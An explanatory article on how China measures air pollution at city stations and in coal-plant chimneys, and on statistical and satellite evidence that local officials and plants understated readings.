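# Automated emissions monitoring and the manipulation of pollution data in China

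## How pollution is measured in China and who gains from a low reading

China measures air pollution with two systems. Fixed stations sample the air in cities, and instruments inside the chimneys of power plants and factories measure the exhaust gas. Higher levels of government use the city readings to judge local leaders, while environmental regulators use the chimney readings to check whether a firm meets its emission limit. Low readings therefore benefit both mayors and plant managers, and for years their own staff handled the data.

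In *Turning a Blind Eye?*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2018) date the first published doubts about the official figures to 2008. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) report that the United States embassy in Beijing began posting hourly fine-particle readings on Twitter that same year, and that these were typically higher than the official figures. Public distrust grew, and from 2012 the central government rebuilt the city network around automatic reporting. Economists call this kind of situation a principal-agent problem: one party (here the central government) delegates a task to another (local officials) whose actions it cannot fully observe. The textbook remedy is a better-designed contract. Machines that leave the agent less room to hide things might work better, provided the agent cannot tamper with them.

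### City stations and chimney monitors

An ambient station measures the combined pollution from traffic exhaust, dust, local factory smoke and other sources, including pollution blown in from the next province, so a high reading alone does not identify the source. The stations long measured sulphur dioxide (SO2), nitrogen dioxide and PM10, which is airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. The 2012 reform added ozone, carbon monoxide and the finer particles known as PM2.5.

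Before the reform, local environmental bureau staff collected the readings and submitted them to the central authority, which did not validate them. In the city studies, automation means the switch to stations that send readings directly to the central government in real time. The central government can then compare nearby stations, and a disagreement between them triggers an alert. Most of the money, over 2 billion yuan, went on instruments for the newly added pollutants. Greenstone and colleagues stress that the instruments and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, and that only the way the data reached the central government changed.

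The instruments in a plant's chimney, called a continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS), automatically measure pollutant concentrations and upload them, usually every hour. Their readings are on a quite different scale from those for city air. In the cities that Greenstone and colleagues studied, the average PM10 reading after automation was 99.5 micrograms per cubic metre. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) reports an average SO2 reading in the stacks of 256 coal power plants of 93.6 milligrams per cubic metre, a unit a thousand times larger.

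Estimates of how many plants carry such monitors depend on whether they include plants monitored by local governments. *People power*, a China Dialogue article on citizens who follow the data, reports that the ministry's system covers about 25,000 major polluters, which produce over 75% of China's industrial emissions. A project page of the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, lists more than 30,000 plants under central monitoring and over 200,000 more under local governments.

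Automatic monitoring works rather differently at city stations and at plants. At city stations, automation took control of the data away from the officials who are judged on it. At plants, the polluting firm must install, use and maintain the equipment, or pay a contractor to do so, and then connect it to the government's platform. The data is uploaded automatically, but every step before that happens on the firm's premises.

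### One reading, from probe to website

The Ministry of Environmental Protection's *Specifications for continuous emissions monitoring of SO2, NOX, and particulate matter* (2017) describe the chain in detail. They replaced the 2007 version in March 2018, so plants in the studies of 2013 to 2016 were subject to the older version.

An extractive system measures SO2 at a coal plant by pumping gas out of the stack to an analyser. The sample enters through a probe downstream of the equipment that cleans the gas, then passes through a filter into a tube. The plant must keep the tube at 120 °C or more and at least 10 °C above the temperature at which the moisture would condense, because SO2 dissolves in water and some would be lost in a wet tube before reaching the analyser. The tube ends in a small equipment room, in principle no more than 70 metres away. In the common cold-dry design, a cooler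 in this room, held between 2 and 6 °C, removes the water before the gas enters the analyser.

If the analyser shows 59.5 parts per million of SO2, multiplying by 64/22.4 (the weight of a mole of SO2 over its volume) gives 170 milligrams per cubic metre.

The analyser needs regular calibration. Technicians, or the machine itself, feed it a gas that contains practically no pollutant and then a gas of certified concentration, and adjust the reading to match. Systems that do this automatically must do it at least every 24 hours, and extractive systems without that function at least every 7 days. Every three months, the test gas must pass through the whole sampling path, from the tip of the probe back through the tube and filters. This can reveal a leak or blockage in the tube that a test at the analyser alone would miss.

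The signals then go to the data unit, a computer that converts them into reportable values. For dust monitors, technicians enter the slope and intercept of a line they have fitted to manual measurements. If a gas analyser fails its comparison with a manual reference method, they may enter a correction coefficient. These steps are legitimate and probably unavoidable, but they mean that the published figure depends, by design, on numbers typed into software as well as on the sensor's signal.

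### The oxygen correction

A plant could meet almost any concentration limit by blowing fresh air into the stack. The mass of SO2 would stay the same and each cubic metre would hold less of it. To prevent this, the Ministry of Environmental Protection's *Emission standard of air pollutants for thermal power plants* (2011), known as GB 13223, obliges plants to convert every measured concentration to a fixed oxygen level. For coal boilers that level is 6%:

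reported value = measured value × (21 − 6) / (21 − measured oxygen in per cent)

The 21 in the formula is the approximate percentage of oxygen in air. Suppose undiluted flue gas has pollutant concentration c and oxygen content O, and air makes up a fraction f of the final mixture. The measured concentration is then (1 − f) × c, and the measured oxygen is (1 − f) × O + 21 × f. Subtracting the measured oxygen from 21 leaves (1 − f) × (21 − O). Dividing the measured concentration by this difference cancels the factor (1 − f), so the ratio is the same however much air was added.

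From July 2014, the limit for most existing coal boilers outside the strictest areas was 200. With the SO2 reading of 170, if the oxygen sensor shows 9%, the reported value is 170 × 15/12, or 212.5, and the plant is over the limit. If the sensor shows 7%, the reported value is 170 × 15/14, or about 182, and the plant complies. Lowering the oxygen reading to 8.25% or less therefore brings the plant within the limit without any change to the SO2 analyser.

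The correction protects against dilution only if the oxygen reading is accurate. If air leaks into the sample, by accident or otherwise, the SO2 reading falls and the oxygen reading rises, and the two effects cancel in the corrected value. Someone who wants to lower the reported value without touching the SO2 analyser has to make the oxygen reading too low.

Readings can also be inaccurate without tampering. Under the 2017 specifications, an oxygen sensor measuring gas with more than 5% oxygen passes its accuracy test if its relative error is within 15%. A sensor that showed 7.65% when the true level was 9% would just pass, and it would lower a pollutant reading of 212.5 to 191. For SO2 between 143 and 715 milligrams, the average error may reach 57 milligrams in either direction. A plant near its limit can therefore appear to comply when it doesn't, or appear to exceed the limit when it complies.

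The formula also becomes unreliable when a boiler shuts down. Air fills the duct, oxygen rises towards 21%, and the divisor shrinks towards zero. At 19% oxygen, the multiplier is 7.5. China Dialogue reports that University of Chicago researchers found 12,596 apparent violations in eight months of raw CEMS data, but judged only 5,366 to be genuine after checking by hand. The article attributes abnormal peaks after a shutdown to falling airflow in the ducts, and the oxygen correction would presumably make them worse. Regulators therefore need a way to exclude false high readings, but a plant could use any such method to discard real ones.

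### Hourly averages, uploads and gaps

An hourly average counts as valid if it is based on at least 45 minutes of valid data. The data unit must encrypt its results and send them directly to the regulator's system, where the receiving server checks the sender's identity. Before a new system goes into service, inspectors compare a sample of the received figures with those stored at the plant, to one decimal place. If they match, nobody altered the data on the way, but the figures stored at the plant may still have been wrong to begin with.

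From there the hourly averages go to a public website, which flags values above the limit in red.

When a monitor is broken, badly out of calibration or under maintenance, the plant must fill in the missing tonnage, generally with the highest hourly emission from a period of earlier valid hours. That period is 180 hours for a gap of up to a day, and longer for longer gaps or for plants with less complete records. Missing hours therefore tend to raise a plant's reported tonnage. However, the emission limits apply to concentrations, and the Ministry of Environmental Protection prescribes no such filling for those. A plant needs valid data for only 75% of its operating hours in a quarter, so one that ran without a break for 90 days could lose 540 hours and still meet that requirement. Gaps can have legitimate causes, but the rule also leaves room for a plant to create one when its readings would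 be high.

### What officials and firms stand to gain

Chinese city leaders are appointed and hope for promotion, and their superiors assess them every year against set targets. Ghanem and colleagues describe the system as it stood between 2001 and 2010. One measure was the number of blue-sky days, when the city's Air Pollution Index (a daily score, usually determined by PM10) was 100 or less. Two successive Five-Year Plans set targets for the share of such days in a year. The 2009 assessment rules listed environmental protection and emissions reduction as a key indicator for a city's two leaders, the Communist Party secretary and the mayor.

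Counting blue-sky days creates an incentive to lower readings that are just above 100. Lowering a day's reading from 101 to 100 adds a blue-sky day to the count and takes only a very small change on paper, while lowering one from 180 to 120 adds nothing.

How much officials cared about the count is less certain, because they also had to deliver economic growth, which caused pollution. Ghanem and colleagues cite earlier work by Zheng and others, who found that only growth predicted the promotion of party secretaries, while both growth and falling pollution predicted the promotion of mayors. The party secretary is more powerful than the mayor and has a say in most local appointments. Ghanem and colleagues conclude that a secretary who puts growth first may quietly let the mayor meet the environmental target by adjusting the data, though the finding could also mean that secretaries had little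 reason to care about pollution figures. Altering the data let officials report less pollution without slowing growth by closing factories.

A plant benefits mostly by saving money. To lower its emissions, it can run its gas-cleaning equipment harder, buy more expensive low-sulphur coal or change how it operates. A plant with a low reading can avoid those costs if nobody questions it. Karplus and colleagues add that penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the standard, and that the early regulations did not explain how to identify falsification.

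A plant over its limit could therefore report the excess and risk a fine, or falsify its data and risk a smaller one. The chance of being caught falsifying cannot have been large, so falsifying appears to have carried the lower expected fine. This assumes that a plant caught falsifying did not also have to pay for the excess it had hidden.

But the first risk may also have been small. In 2015 a ministry official, Yang Zijiang, said that environmental departments did not base evaluation and enforcement on online monitoring data, and in a 2016 letter the ministry ranked on-site measurements above automatic ones as evidence. If red flags on the website seldom led to fines, managers had less reason to prevent them. However, environmental groups watched the websites and reported violations to the authorities, who could then send inspectors.

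The local regulator was not neutral either. Shaoda Wang, an economist at the University of Chicago, told China Dialogue that penalties on polluters can hurt local growth and that large firms may use this leverage to "capture" the officials who supervise them. City leaders and plant managers are judged by different measuring systems, but both often want low readings.

### When monitoring became automatic

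Studies give different starting years for "real-time monitoring" in China, largely because they mean different things by it.

| Date | System | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Plant stacks | The environment ministry requires certain plants, mainly high emitters, to install and operate CEMS |
| 1 January 2013 | City stations | Deadline for the first 74 cities (496 stations) to automate |
| End of 2013 | Plant stacks | 14,410 firms must begin to upload hourly readings to public provincial websites |
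| 1 January 2014 | City stations | Deadline for another 116 cities (449 stations) |
| November 2014 | City stations | Deadline for the remaining 177 cities (552 new stations) |
| 2016 | City stations | The central government begins to hire private firms to run and maintain the stations |

The plant dates come from Karplus and colleagues and the three deadlines from Greenstone and colleagues. China Dialogue mentions that coal plants were required to fit continuous monitors even before 2007, under a 1997 rule, but the equipment had no common specification then and the data were unreliable. After 2013, some provincial websites were slow or inaccessible at first, and most of the country had a usable one only by 2016. Many smaller power plants still had no CEMS in mid-2016.

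The three waves of cities have 1,497 stations in total. The dates are deadlines, and half of the cities in the first wave and 14% of those in the second switched early. A study that dates real-time city monitoring from 2015 is probably using the first full calendar year after the last deadline. In 2016, responsibility for looking after the instruments changed, but the readings were already going straight to the central government.

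### Leaving out, making up and tampering

People use "manipulation" for at least three different acts, and automatic transmission affects each of them differently.

Selective reporting means publishing favourable measurements and leaving out unfavourable ones, without altering any figures. Before automation, a local bureau could drop the worst hours or days and still meet the minimum data requirements, which were 12 hours of readings for a daily PM10 average, 5 days for a monthly average and 60 days for an annual one. A city could in principle have discarded five-sixths of the year's readings and still published a valid annual figure. The new system raised the minimums to 20 hours, 27 days and 324 days.

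False figures are numbers that no instrument produced. For example, an official writes down 95 when the station recorded 130, or someone at a plant changes a coefficient in the data unit so that every value comes out a fifth too low.

Physical tampering changes the air or gas an instrument measures instead of editing its readings. The well-known example is spraying water near a city station. A plant can do the equivalent by feeding its analyser gas that is cleaner than the gas in the chimney. Regulators told Greenstone and colleagues that omission and misreporting were the typical methods at city stations, and Greenstone and colleagues suggest that water-spraying, which the press likes to cover, may be less common in routine reporting. The regulators gave an impression rather than a count, mostly of a period when the easier methods were still available.

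Karplus and colleagues point out that a plant might also shift production to dirtier units that have no monitor, a possibility that fits none of the three very well. The published figures would be complete and correct for the units they cover, but the plant's emissions would be higher than the data suggest.

Sending readings from a city station straight to the central government makes omissions hard to conceal, because a missing hour shows up as a gap, and prevents local officials from changing the numbers on the way. It doesn't prevent tampering with the air at the station's inlet. At a power plant, the protection starts later in the process, because the firm's own equipment has already used the coefficients and the oxygen reading to calculate the reported figure before the encrypted upload begins.

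## City air-quality reports that stop just below the limit

In 2007, Chengdu reported 52 days on which its Air Pollution Index (API) was just under the cut-off for a "blue-sky" day and none on which it was just over. Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers* reported that Steven Andrews, an American environmental consultant, found this while reviewing the published readings of dozens of Chinese cities. He had questioned Beijing's figures the year before, and the city government had denied his claims.

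If each of those 52 days had independently had an equal chance of falling above or below the limit, the probability of all of them falling below it would be (1/2)^52, or about one in 4.5 quadrillion.

That calculation assumes even odds and independent days, and neither assumption quite holds. In most cities high readings were rarer than middling ones, so a day near the cut-off was somewhat more likely to fall below it even with honest reporting. Smog also tends to last. If it came in four-day spells, the 52 days would amount to only 13 independent coin tosses, and the chance would rise to one in 8,192. If the odds were also 60 to 40 in favour of the lower side, the chance would be about one in 770. Andrews was also searching dozens of cities for oddities, so he was more likely to find one by chance. The Chengdu count is still very hard to explain as luck, but a claim about China as a whole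 needs a method that allows for the usual distribution of pollution readings.

### How PM10 becomes an index

To get a daily figure, a city averaged its PM10 readings over 24 hours, from noon to noon, and across its stations. It then converted the average into an index using fixed breakpoints. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, and Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the same ones for PM10:

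| PM10 (micrograms per cubic metre) | Index |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50 |
| 150 | 100 |
| 350 | 200 |
| 420 | 300 |
| 500 | 400 |
| 600 | 500 |

Between two breakpoints the index rises in a straight line:

index = lower index + (upper index − lower index) × (PM10 − lower PM10) / (upper PM10 − lower PM10)

A PM10 average of 220 lies between 150 and 350, so its index is 100 + 100 × 70/200, or 135. On 8 August 2008, the day the Beijing Olympics opened, the official API was 94. *Is Beijing Fudging Its Pollution Numbers?* in The New Republic converts that to a PM10 concentration of 138.

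From 50 to 350 micrograms, each index point represents 2 micrograms. A day with a PM10 average of 152 therefore scores 101 and fails, while a day at 150 scores 100 and counts as a blue-sky day. The concentrations differ by 1.3%, which no resident could notice.

Cities calculated separate indexes for PM10, SO2 and nitrogen dioxide, and the highest became the air pollution index (API). In Chen and colleagues' data, PM10 was the main pollutant on 72.9% of days and SO2 on 6.85%. On most of the remaining days, the air was clean enough that cities didn't have to name a main pollutant.

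### Testing for a break

Daily pollution depends on thousands of sources and on the weather, so the distribution of readings over several years should be smooth, with 149 about as common as 151. If officials regularly report 152 as 149, the distribution drops abruptly at 150.

The API is not ideal for this test because the conversion from concentrations to index points can create breaks. Each point covers 1 microgram of PM10 below an index of 50 and 2 micrograms above it, so honest reports should be about twice as common just above 50 as just below. Chen and colleagues did find a jump there, from 1,408 days at 50 to 2,034 at 51. The PM10 conversion rate does not change at 100. Ghanem and Zhang avoided the problem by obtaining confidential daily concentrations for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010.

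They used a test that the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008. For one city it works like this:

1. Sort the PM10 readings into narrow bins, with a bin edge exactly at 150. The bin width is 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation and n the number of days. With ten years of data and a typical σ of 66 micrograms, each bin is about 2.2 micrograms wide.
2. Divide the share of days in each bin by the bin width, which gives the height of the curve at that point.
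3. Fit a straight line to the heights below 150 and another to those above. Bins near the cut-off get the most weight, and bins more than 15 bin widths away get none.
4. Extend both lines to 150 and read off their heights there, f− from below and f+ from above.
5. Calculate θ = ln f+ − ln f−. If the curve has no break, θ is close to zero. If days just above the limit are half as common as days just below, θ is about −0.69.
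6. Divide θ by its standard error to get a t-statistic. With a smooth curve, values below −1.645 should occur only 5% of the time.

The t-statistic measures how confident one can be that a break exists, not how many days a city misreported, so a city with a higher t-statistic did not necessarily misreport on more days.

### The break grew after 2003

Chen and colleagues studied almost 127,000 daily reports from 37 large cities, covering June 2000 to October 2009. They counted 1,367 reports with an API of 99, 1,005 with 100 and only 509 with 101.

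In 2003 the central government began requiring any city that wanted the title of "national environmental protection model city" to have blue-sky days for at least 80% of the year. It raised the requirement to 85% in 2007. The table converts the θ values of Chen and colleagues into percentages. A value of 100% would mean there was no break at the limit, and 50% would mean that days just above the limit were half as common as days just below it. Chen and colleagues had to calculate the PM10 concentrations from the published API.

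| Sample | API | PM10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 66% | 60% |
| 2003–2006 | 38% | 50% |
| 2007–2009 | 41% | 52% |
| Model cities, from the year before their award | 21% | 43% |
| All other observations | 59% | 58% |

The break grew when the award began to depend on blue-sky days, although much less in the PM10 series than in the API. The award cannot be the only cause, because the break existed before 2003. The break also did not shrink after a city won, and Chen and colleagues knew of no city that had ever lost the title. But blue-sky days still counted in every city's yearly assessment.

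Chen and colleagues also checked whether reports changed when a city was running short of blue-sky days. A city with 250 such days by 30 September needed another 42 in the remaining 92 days to reach 80%, a "pressure" of 46%. In the last quarter of the year a city won the award, it was 6.2 percentage points more likely to report PM10 between 140 and 150 under a pressure of 60% than under one of 10%, and 3.0 points less likely to report it between 151 and 160. These effects are large, since only 5.9% and 2.3% of all reports fell into those ranges. However, the award-year estimate depends on only six of the 37 cities, those that won the award in 2003 or later.

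After adjusting for weather and national trends, Chen and colleagues found no significant improvement in winning cities around the time of their award, whether measured by the API, visibility or aerosol optical depth (AOD), a satellite measure of how much sunlight airborne particles block.

### About half the cities

Ghanem and Zhang report that about half of the cities have a suspicious break in their PM10 data. They list 61 cities, but nine of these do not reach the −1.645 cutoff in the main version of the test, which leaves 52 cities, or 46%. Chengdu has a t-statistic of −8.6, which fits Andrews's count. Beijing has a t-statistic of −8.7, while Shanghai shows no break.

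If all the cities had reported honestly, five or six should have failed the test by chance. The same tables allow another check, which Ghanem and Zhang don't discuss. Eleven cities have a t-statistic above +1.645, so days just over the limit were suspiciously common there, and no official had a reason to arrange that. Chance should have produced only five or six of these as well. The test therefore seems to produce too many false positives, possibly because it treats each day of a smog spell as independent evidence. Some of the weaker cases among the 52 may also be false positives, but an error rate of that size cannot account for most of them.

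Two further comparisons support the main result. Ghanem and Zhang ran the test at 100 and 200 micrograms, where officials gained nothing by reporting a slightly lower figure, and found no breaks except a few that they attributed to sparse data. Nineteen cities failed the test for SO2, which seldom determined whether a day met the limit.

### Which days looked doubtful

To find out when misreporting happened, Ghanem and Zhang compared 13 pairs of cities. The cities in each pair were in the same province and were each other's nearest neighbours. Within each pair they matched days with the same visibility, wind speed, temperature and rainfall. The weather records came from weather stations, whose staff had no stake in the pollution figures. If true pollution is the same on such days, both cities should report the same spread of API values.

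Nine of the 13 pairs showed differences, mostly on days with good visibility and little wind. Ghanem and Zhang think officials chose these days because nobody would question a good score under a fairly clear sky, and there was little wind to blow the pollution away.

That is plausible, but calm weather could also produce real differences. Wind mixes the air of neighbouring cities, and without it each city keeps more of its own pollution. The visibility records also don't go above 7 or 10 miles, so days in the clearest group may have had quite different pollution levels. The matching shows that two cities' reports differ under certain conditions, which is evidence of misreporting only if we assume their air was equally polluted.

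The difference between Xi'an and its neighbour Xianyang is harder to explain away. Under one combination of weather conditions, Xi'an reported almost no days with an API between 100 and 125, while Xianyang had no such gap.

### Estimating the number of altered days

In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) estimated how many days each of 111 cities had falsely reported as below the limit. To do this, they needed to know what the distribution of reported pollution levels would have looked like if the cities had reported honestly.

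In their 2018 working paper, Ghanem and colleagues assume that officials altered readings only to turn a failed day into a blue-sky day, and that the true and reported values for those days both lay between 135 and 180 micrograms. Under these assumptions, readings outside that range are genuine. Individual readings inside it may be false, but the total number of days in the range is still right, because altering a reading never moves a day out of it.

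The next step is to fit a smooth curve to one city's readings for one year. Each reading outside the window counts at its exact value. Each reading inside counts only as "somewhere between 135 and 180", which statisticians call a censored observation. If g is the density of the curve and G(x) is the share of days at or below x, a reading x outside the window contributes g(x) to the likelihood, and a reading inside contributes G(180) − G(135). The fitted curve is the one that makes the whole year's data most likely. Ghanem and colleagues chose a very flexible family of curves, the generalized beta distribution of the second kind.

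The fitted curve estimates the true share of days at or below 150. If a city reported 80% blue-sky days and the curve implies 76%, the difference is 4% of all days, or about 15 days a year. In that case, 5% of the reported blue-sky days (4/80) were false.

The estimates for Beijing range from 4% to 16.8% of reported blue-sky days, depending on the year, and total 208.1 days between 2001 and 2010. The other cities that reported for the whole decade average 93.9 days each, and the highest total is 395.9 days, or nearly 40 a year.

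These numbers depend on the window, which may be too narrow for some cities. In Xi'an, the gap in reports reaches an API of 125, which corresponds to a PM10 level of 200, above the window's upper edge of 180. If officials there lowered readings that were above 180, the method would treat the reduced number of days in that range as genuine, and its estimate would probably be too low.

Ghanem and colleagues then tested whether 48 characteristics of mayors and party secretaries predicted more altered days. They used a procedure that keeps only the useful predictors, and it kept one, whether the party secretary had a degree from an elite university. In the working paper, cities under secretaries with such degrees had 2.4 more altered days a year. Ghanem and colleagues suspect that these secretaries had better chances of promotion and so more to lose from a missed target. The link between altered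 data and later promotion is weak, though, with a correlation of 0.11 for elite graduates and −0.05 for the others.

### Could emergency measures explain the break?

Cities could also actually reduce pollution when a day looked close to the limit or a year looked close to the blue-sky target. Officials at the environment ministry told Ghanem and Zhang that some local governments temporarily closed factories, cut energy supply or ordered firms to burn better fuel to reach their target number of blue-sky days. Such measures would move days from just above the limit to just below it without anyone falsifying the data.

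Ghanem and Zhang reply that measures like these can produce a cluster of days below the limit but not a sudden drop in the number of days right at it. The day's PM10 level is the sum of a part the city controls and a part it doesn't, mainly the weather. Even if officials aim for exactly 145, the uncontrolled part scatters the results on both sides of 150.

Suppose a city closes factories to aim for a PM10 level of 140 micrograms on every doubtful day, and the results follow a bell curve around that target with a standard deviation of 20 micrograms. By a rough calculation, a level of 152 (an API of 101) would then be about 10% rarer than a level of 148 (an API of 99). Chen and colleagues found that an API of 101 was 63% rarer than one of 99. A drop that steep would require a standard deviation of about 6 micrograms, and the city would have to intervene on every day near the limit. A large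 city can't control its air that precisely by closing factories. Chen and colleagues cite measurements in Beijing in which wind, rain and humidity accounted for 40% of the variation in PM10.

Officials can bring a day's average just below the limit by omitting selected readings. Suppose a day's 24 hourly readings average 155 and the two highest are both 215. If the city declares those two readings faulty, the remaining 22 average 149.5 and the day meets the limit of 150. The rules required only 12 hourly readings. A break at 150 therefore cannot show whether officials invented numbers or left some out.

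Chen and colleagues tested the objection with outside data. If cities had really held their air just below the limit, AOD and visibility should also show a break, especially on days with an API between 80 and 120. AOD showed no break, and visibility had breaks only at round numbers, because the observers estimate distances by eye. This supports Ghanem and Zhang only weakly, since AOD follows PM10 loosely and would blur even a real break. Chen and colleagues also expected AOD and visibility to track the API less closely near 100 if officials were altering reports there, but they did not find this. A change from 104 to 99 may be too small to show up in such rough measures.

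The clustering is also absent after automation, although cities could still close factories then.

This reply has one weakness, since staff who could see the hourly readings would know by early morning whether the daily average was close to the limit. If the first 18 hours averaged 152, the last six would need to average only 144 to bring the daily figure down to 150. City-wide measures act too slowly and unpredictably to do that, but spraying water around a station might. That would be tampering rather than an improvement in the city's air, so it doesn't support the innocent explanation.

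### Misreporting that leaves no break

Subtracting 50 micrograms from every reading shifts the whole curve to the left but leaves it smooth. Ghanem and Zhang mention this case but think cities were unlikely to avoid a break, because officials reporting day by day could not know how the full set of readings would turn out. But a fixed subtraction doesn't require that knowledge. A better reason to doubt that cities subtracted very large amounts is probably that people might have noticed on visibly smoggy days.

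Large understatements on single days are also hard to detect. If a city reports 140 on a day when the true level was 230, it gains a blue-sky day, but the missing reading comes from the upper tail of the distribution, where removing a few days leaves no visible discontinuity. The censored likelihood method assumes such cases don't occur, so its totals cover only small alterations close to the limit.

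Comparisons with independent instruments could reveal differences at any pollution level, but few existed at the time. Chen and colleagues describe a group whose PM10 readings at Peking University from July to October 2008 rose and fell with the official ones but were 30% higher. Other scientists attributed the gap to differences in sampling and method, so it is weak evidence of manipulation by itself. The break test would not detect a uniform gap like this, whatever its cause.

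Cities could also report more clean days without falsifying readings, by choosing where to measure. Beijing closed its two most polluted stations in 2006 and in 2008 began to include sites 15 to 20 kilometres from the centre, according to an article by Andrews for Dialogue Earth. He calculated that without these changes the city would have reported about 71 fewer blue-sky days in 2010 than the 286 it announced. Ghanem and colleagues' estimate for altered readings in Beijing works out at about 21 days a year. If both figures are roughly right, changing the stations added more blue-sky days in 2010 than altering readings near the limit did in an average year.

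## Coal-plant monitors compared with satellite readings

On 1 July 2014, China tightened the SO2 limit for existing coal power plants. In most of the country the limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre. In the key regions, 47 polluted and populous cities mainly around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, it fell from 400 to 50. The monitors in the plants' chimneys then recorded large reductions in SO2. Karplus and colleagues checked these against readings from a NASA satellite, which plant managers could not alter.

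The study used hourly stack data from 256 plants in Guangdong, Hubei, Shandong and Shanghai, which had published data since November 2013 and so had a record from before the deadline. Before July 2014, the 143 plants outside the key regions averaged 170 milligrams, already below their new limit. The 113 plants in the key regions averaged 89 and needed a 44% cut just to bring their average down to 50.

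### What a satellite can measure around one plant

The Ozone Monitoring Instrument, on NASA's Aura satellite, estimates the total SO2 in the column of air above a patch of ground. NASA publishes one value a day for each quarter-degree grid cell, which measures about 28 kilometres from north to south and slightly less from east to west. Karplus and colleagues drew a circle with a radius of 35 kilometres around each plant and averaged all the cells it touched. Each plant's average therefore covered roughly a dozen cells, or 8,000 square kilometres.

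Any other source of SO2 in that area also affects the average. In *Tracking emissions in China*, an interview published with Stauffer, Karplus explained that SO2 suits the purpose because it comes from large industrial sites, especially coal plants, and not from vehicles. It also doesn't last long in the air. To keep neighbouring power plants from affecting the comparison, Karplus and colleagues used only 35 relatively isolated plants, each with at least half of the generating capacity in its circle and, on average, just over 80%.

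A stack monitor measures the concentration of SO2 in a plant's exhaust, while the satellite responds to the total amount of SO2. If a plant halves its concentration but burns twice as much coal, the stack reading halves and the satellite reading doesn't change.

Even if the stack monitors are accurate, satellite readings should usually fall by a smaller percentage than stack readings, because satellites also detect SO2 from other sources. If a plant produces 60% of the SO2 in the circle around it and cuts its emissions by 40%, the total falls by only 24%. A gap between the two declines is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. A better test is whether the two readings agree less where the new limit was hardest to meet.

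### Measuring the change at the deadline

Karplus and colleagues ran the same regression on the monthly stack readings and the monthly satellite averages. The regression estimates how much SO2 changed from July 2014 onward, after accounting for each plant's average in each calendar year and the seasonal pattern shared by all plants. For the satellite readings, it also adjusts for temperature, rain, humidity, wind and missing observations.

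Only 2014 has months on both sides of the deadline. Since each plant has a separate average for each year, the estimate amounts to the change between the two halves of 2014, minus the usual seasonal change. For example, if a plant's readings fell by 30% between the first and second half of 2014, and the season alone usually accounts for a 5% fall, the estimated effect is ln(0.70) − ln(0.95), or −0.305.

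Changes here are given in log points, which are differences between natural logarithms. A change of x log points is a proportional change of e^x − 1, so −0.305 is a fall of 26%. Karplus and colleagues treat log points as percentages in their text, and Stauffer repeats those figures. This makes little difference for small changes but overstates large falls. For example, a fall they give as 53.6% is about 41%. The table gives both units.

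| Plants | Stack monitors | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 | −0.139 (−13%) | not compared |
| All 35 isolated plants | −0.368 (−31%) | −0.183 (−17%) |
| Isolated, outside key regions | −0.325 (−28%) | −0.208 (−19%) |
| Isolated, in key regions | −0.509 (−40%) | 0.004 (0%) |
| Isolated, in key regions, 1,000 megawatts or more | −0.536 (−41%) | 0.016 (+2%) |

Outside the key regions, both the plant monitors and the satellite recorded a clear fall in SO2. The satellite's fall was about two-thirds as large as the monitors', a gap that other sources of SO2 in the circle around each plant could easily explain. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, the two falls were almost identical, at 0.268 and 0.270. The closeness of that match is probably partly luck, because some of the SO2 in those circles must still have come from other sources.

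In the key regions, stack readings fell by 40%, but satellite readings did not fall. Karplus and colleagues say one possible explanation is that stack data were falsified or selectively omitted.

### Plants that reported their own violations

If plants in the key regions were falsifying their data, many of them did not change it enough to appear compliant. Karplus and colleagues calculated how often each plant's hourly readings were below its limit. In the key regions, this compliance rate fell from 100% before the deadline to around 50% after it. The average reading after the deadline was 64.9 milligrams, above the limit of 50, and in June 2016 nearly half of the plants there had yet to comply. Outside the key regions, compliance dipped slightly from 90% for a few months and was close to 100% by early 2015.

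Karplus told Stauffer that firms "could be both manipulating their data and complying less". A manager who could report any number would presumably have reported one below the limit of 50, but some plants may have falsified their data while others reported honestly, or a plant may have understated its readings without getting them under the limit. Turning the monitor off during the worst hours would also produce this pattern, because the compliance rate counts only hours with a reading.

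The gaps in the data give a further hint. Karplus and colleagues looked at periods, averaging 19 days, when readings were missing and firms reported that their emissions controls were not working properly. Plants in the key regions reported much better compliance after such a gap than before it, while reported compliance elsewhere changed little.

A plant might have used the gap to adjust its monitor or to repair the broken equipment, and repairs would also be expected to improve later readings. Nineteen days is an ordinary length for maintenance. *Substantial emission reductions from Chinese power plants* (Tang, Qu and colleagues, 2019) reports that plants must shut down at least once a year for an overhaul of 9 to 30 days. The contrast between regions doesn't show which explanation is right, since plants outside the key regions were nearly all compliant and had less to repair or to hide.

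### Other ways to explain the mismatch

Plants may have shifted production to boilers without monitors, and this is the alternative explanation that is hardest to dismiss. Karplus and colleagues accept that it fits their results as well as falsification does.

A plant could also have offset a 40% fall in concentration by burning more coal, but it would have had to produce about two-thirds more exhaust gas, which is a large increase to make in the middle of a year.

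Karplus and colleagues checked whether neighbouring factories had increased their emissions just as the power plants reduced theirs. Stack data from other monitored firms within 35 kilometres showed no significant change, and in the key regions the estimated change was a decrease. This check relies on the same kind of self-reported data that is in question, although the new limit didn't apply to those firms and so gave them no new reason to falsify their data. It also leaves out sources too small to have a monitor.

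Heating is a less likely cause, because heating boilers run from November to March and the deadline was in July. The results were also similar when Karplus and colleagues dropped the winter months.

The bigger weakness is that the key-region estimate is based on only 190 monthly observations, probably from just six to eight plants. A plant with a complete record would contribute 33 observations, and the 35 isolated plants contributed just under 26 each on average.

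The estimates are imprecise because there are so few plants, and the standard errors are probably too small for the same reason. The 95% confidence interval for the satellite readings runs from a fall of about 17% to a rise of 22%. If the satellite readings had followed the stack readings as they did in the rest of the country, they would have fallen by about 28%, well outside that range. But the interval for the stack readings runs from a fall of 4% to a fall of 62%, and if the true fall was near 4%, the satellite had little to detect. The satellite changes inside and outside the key regions also differ by only about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

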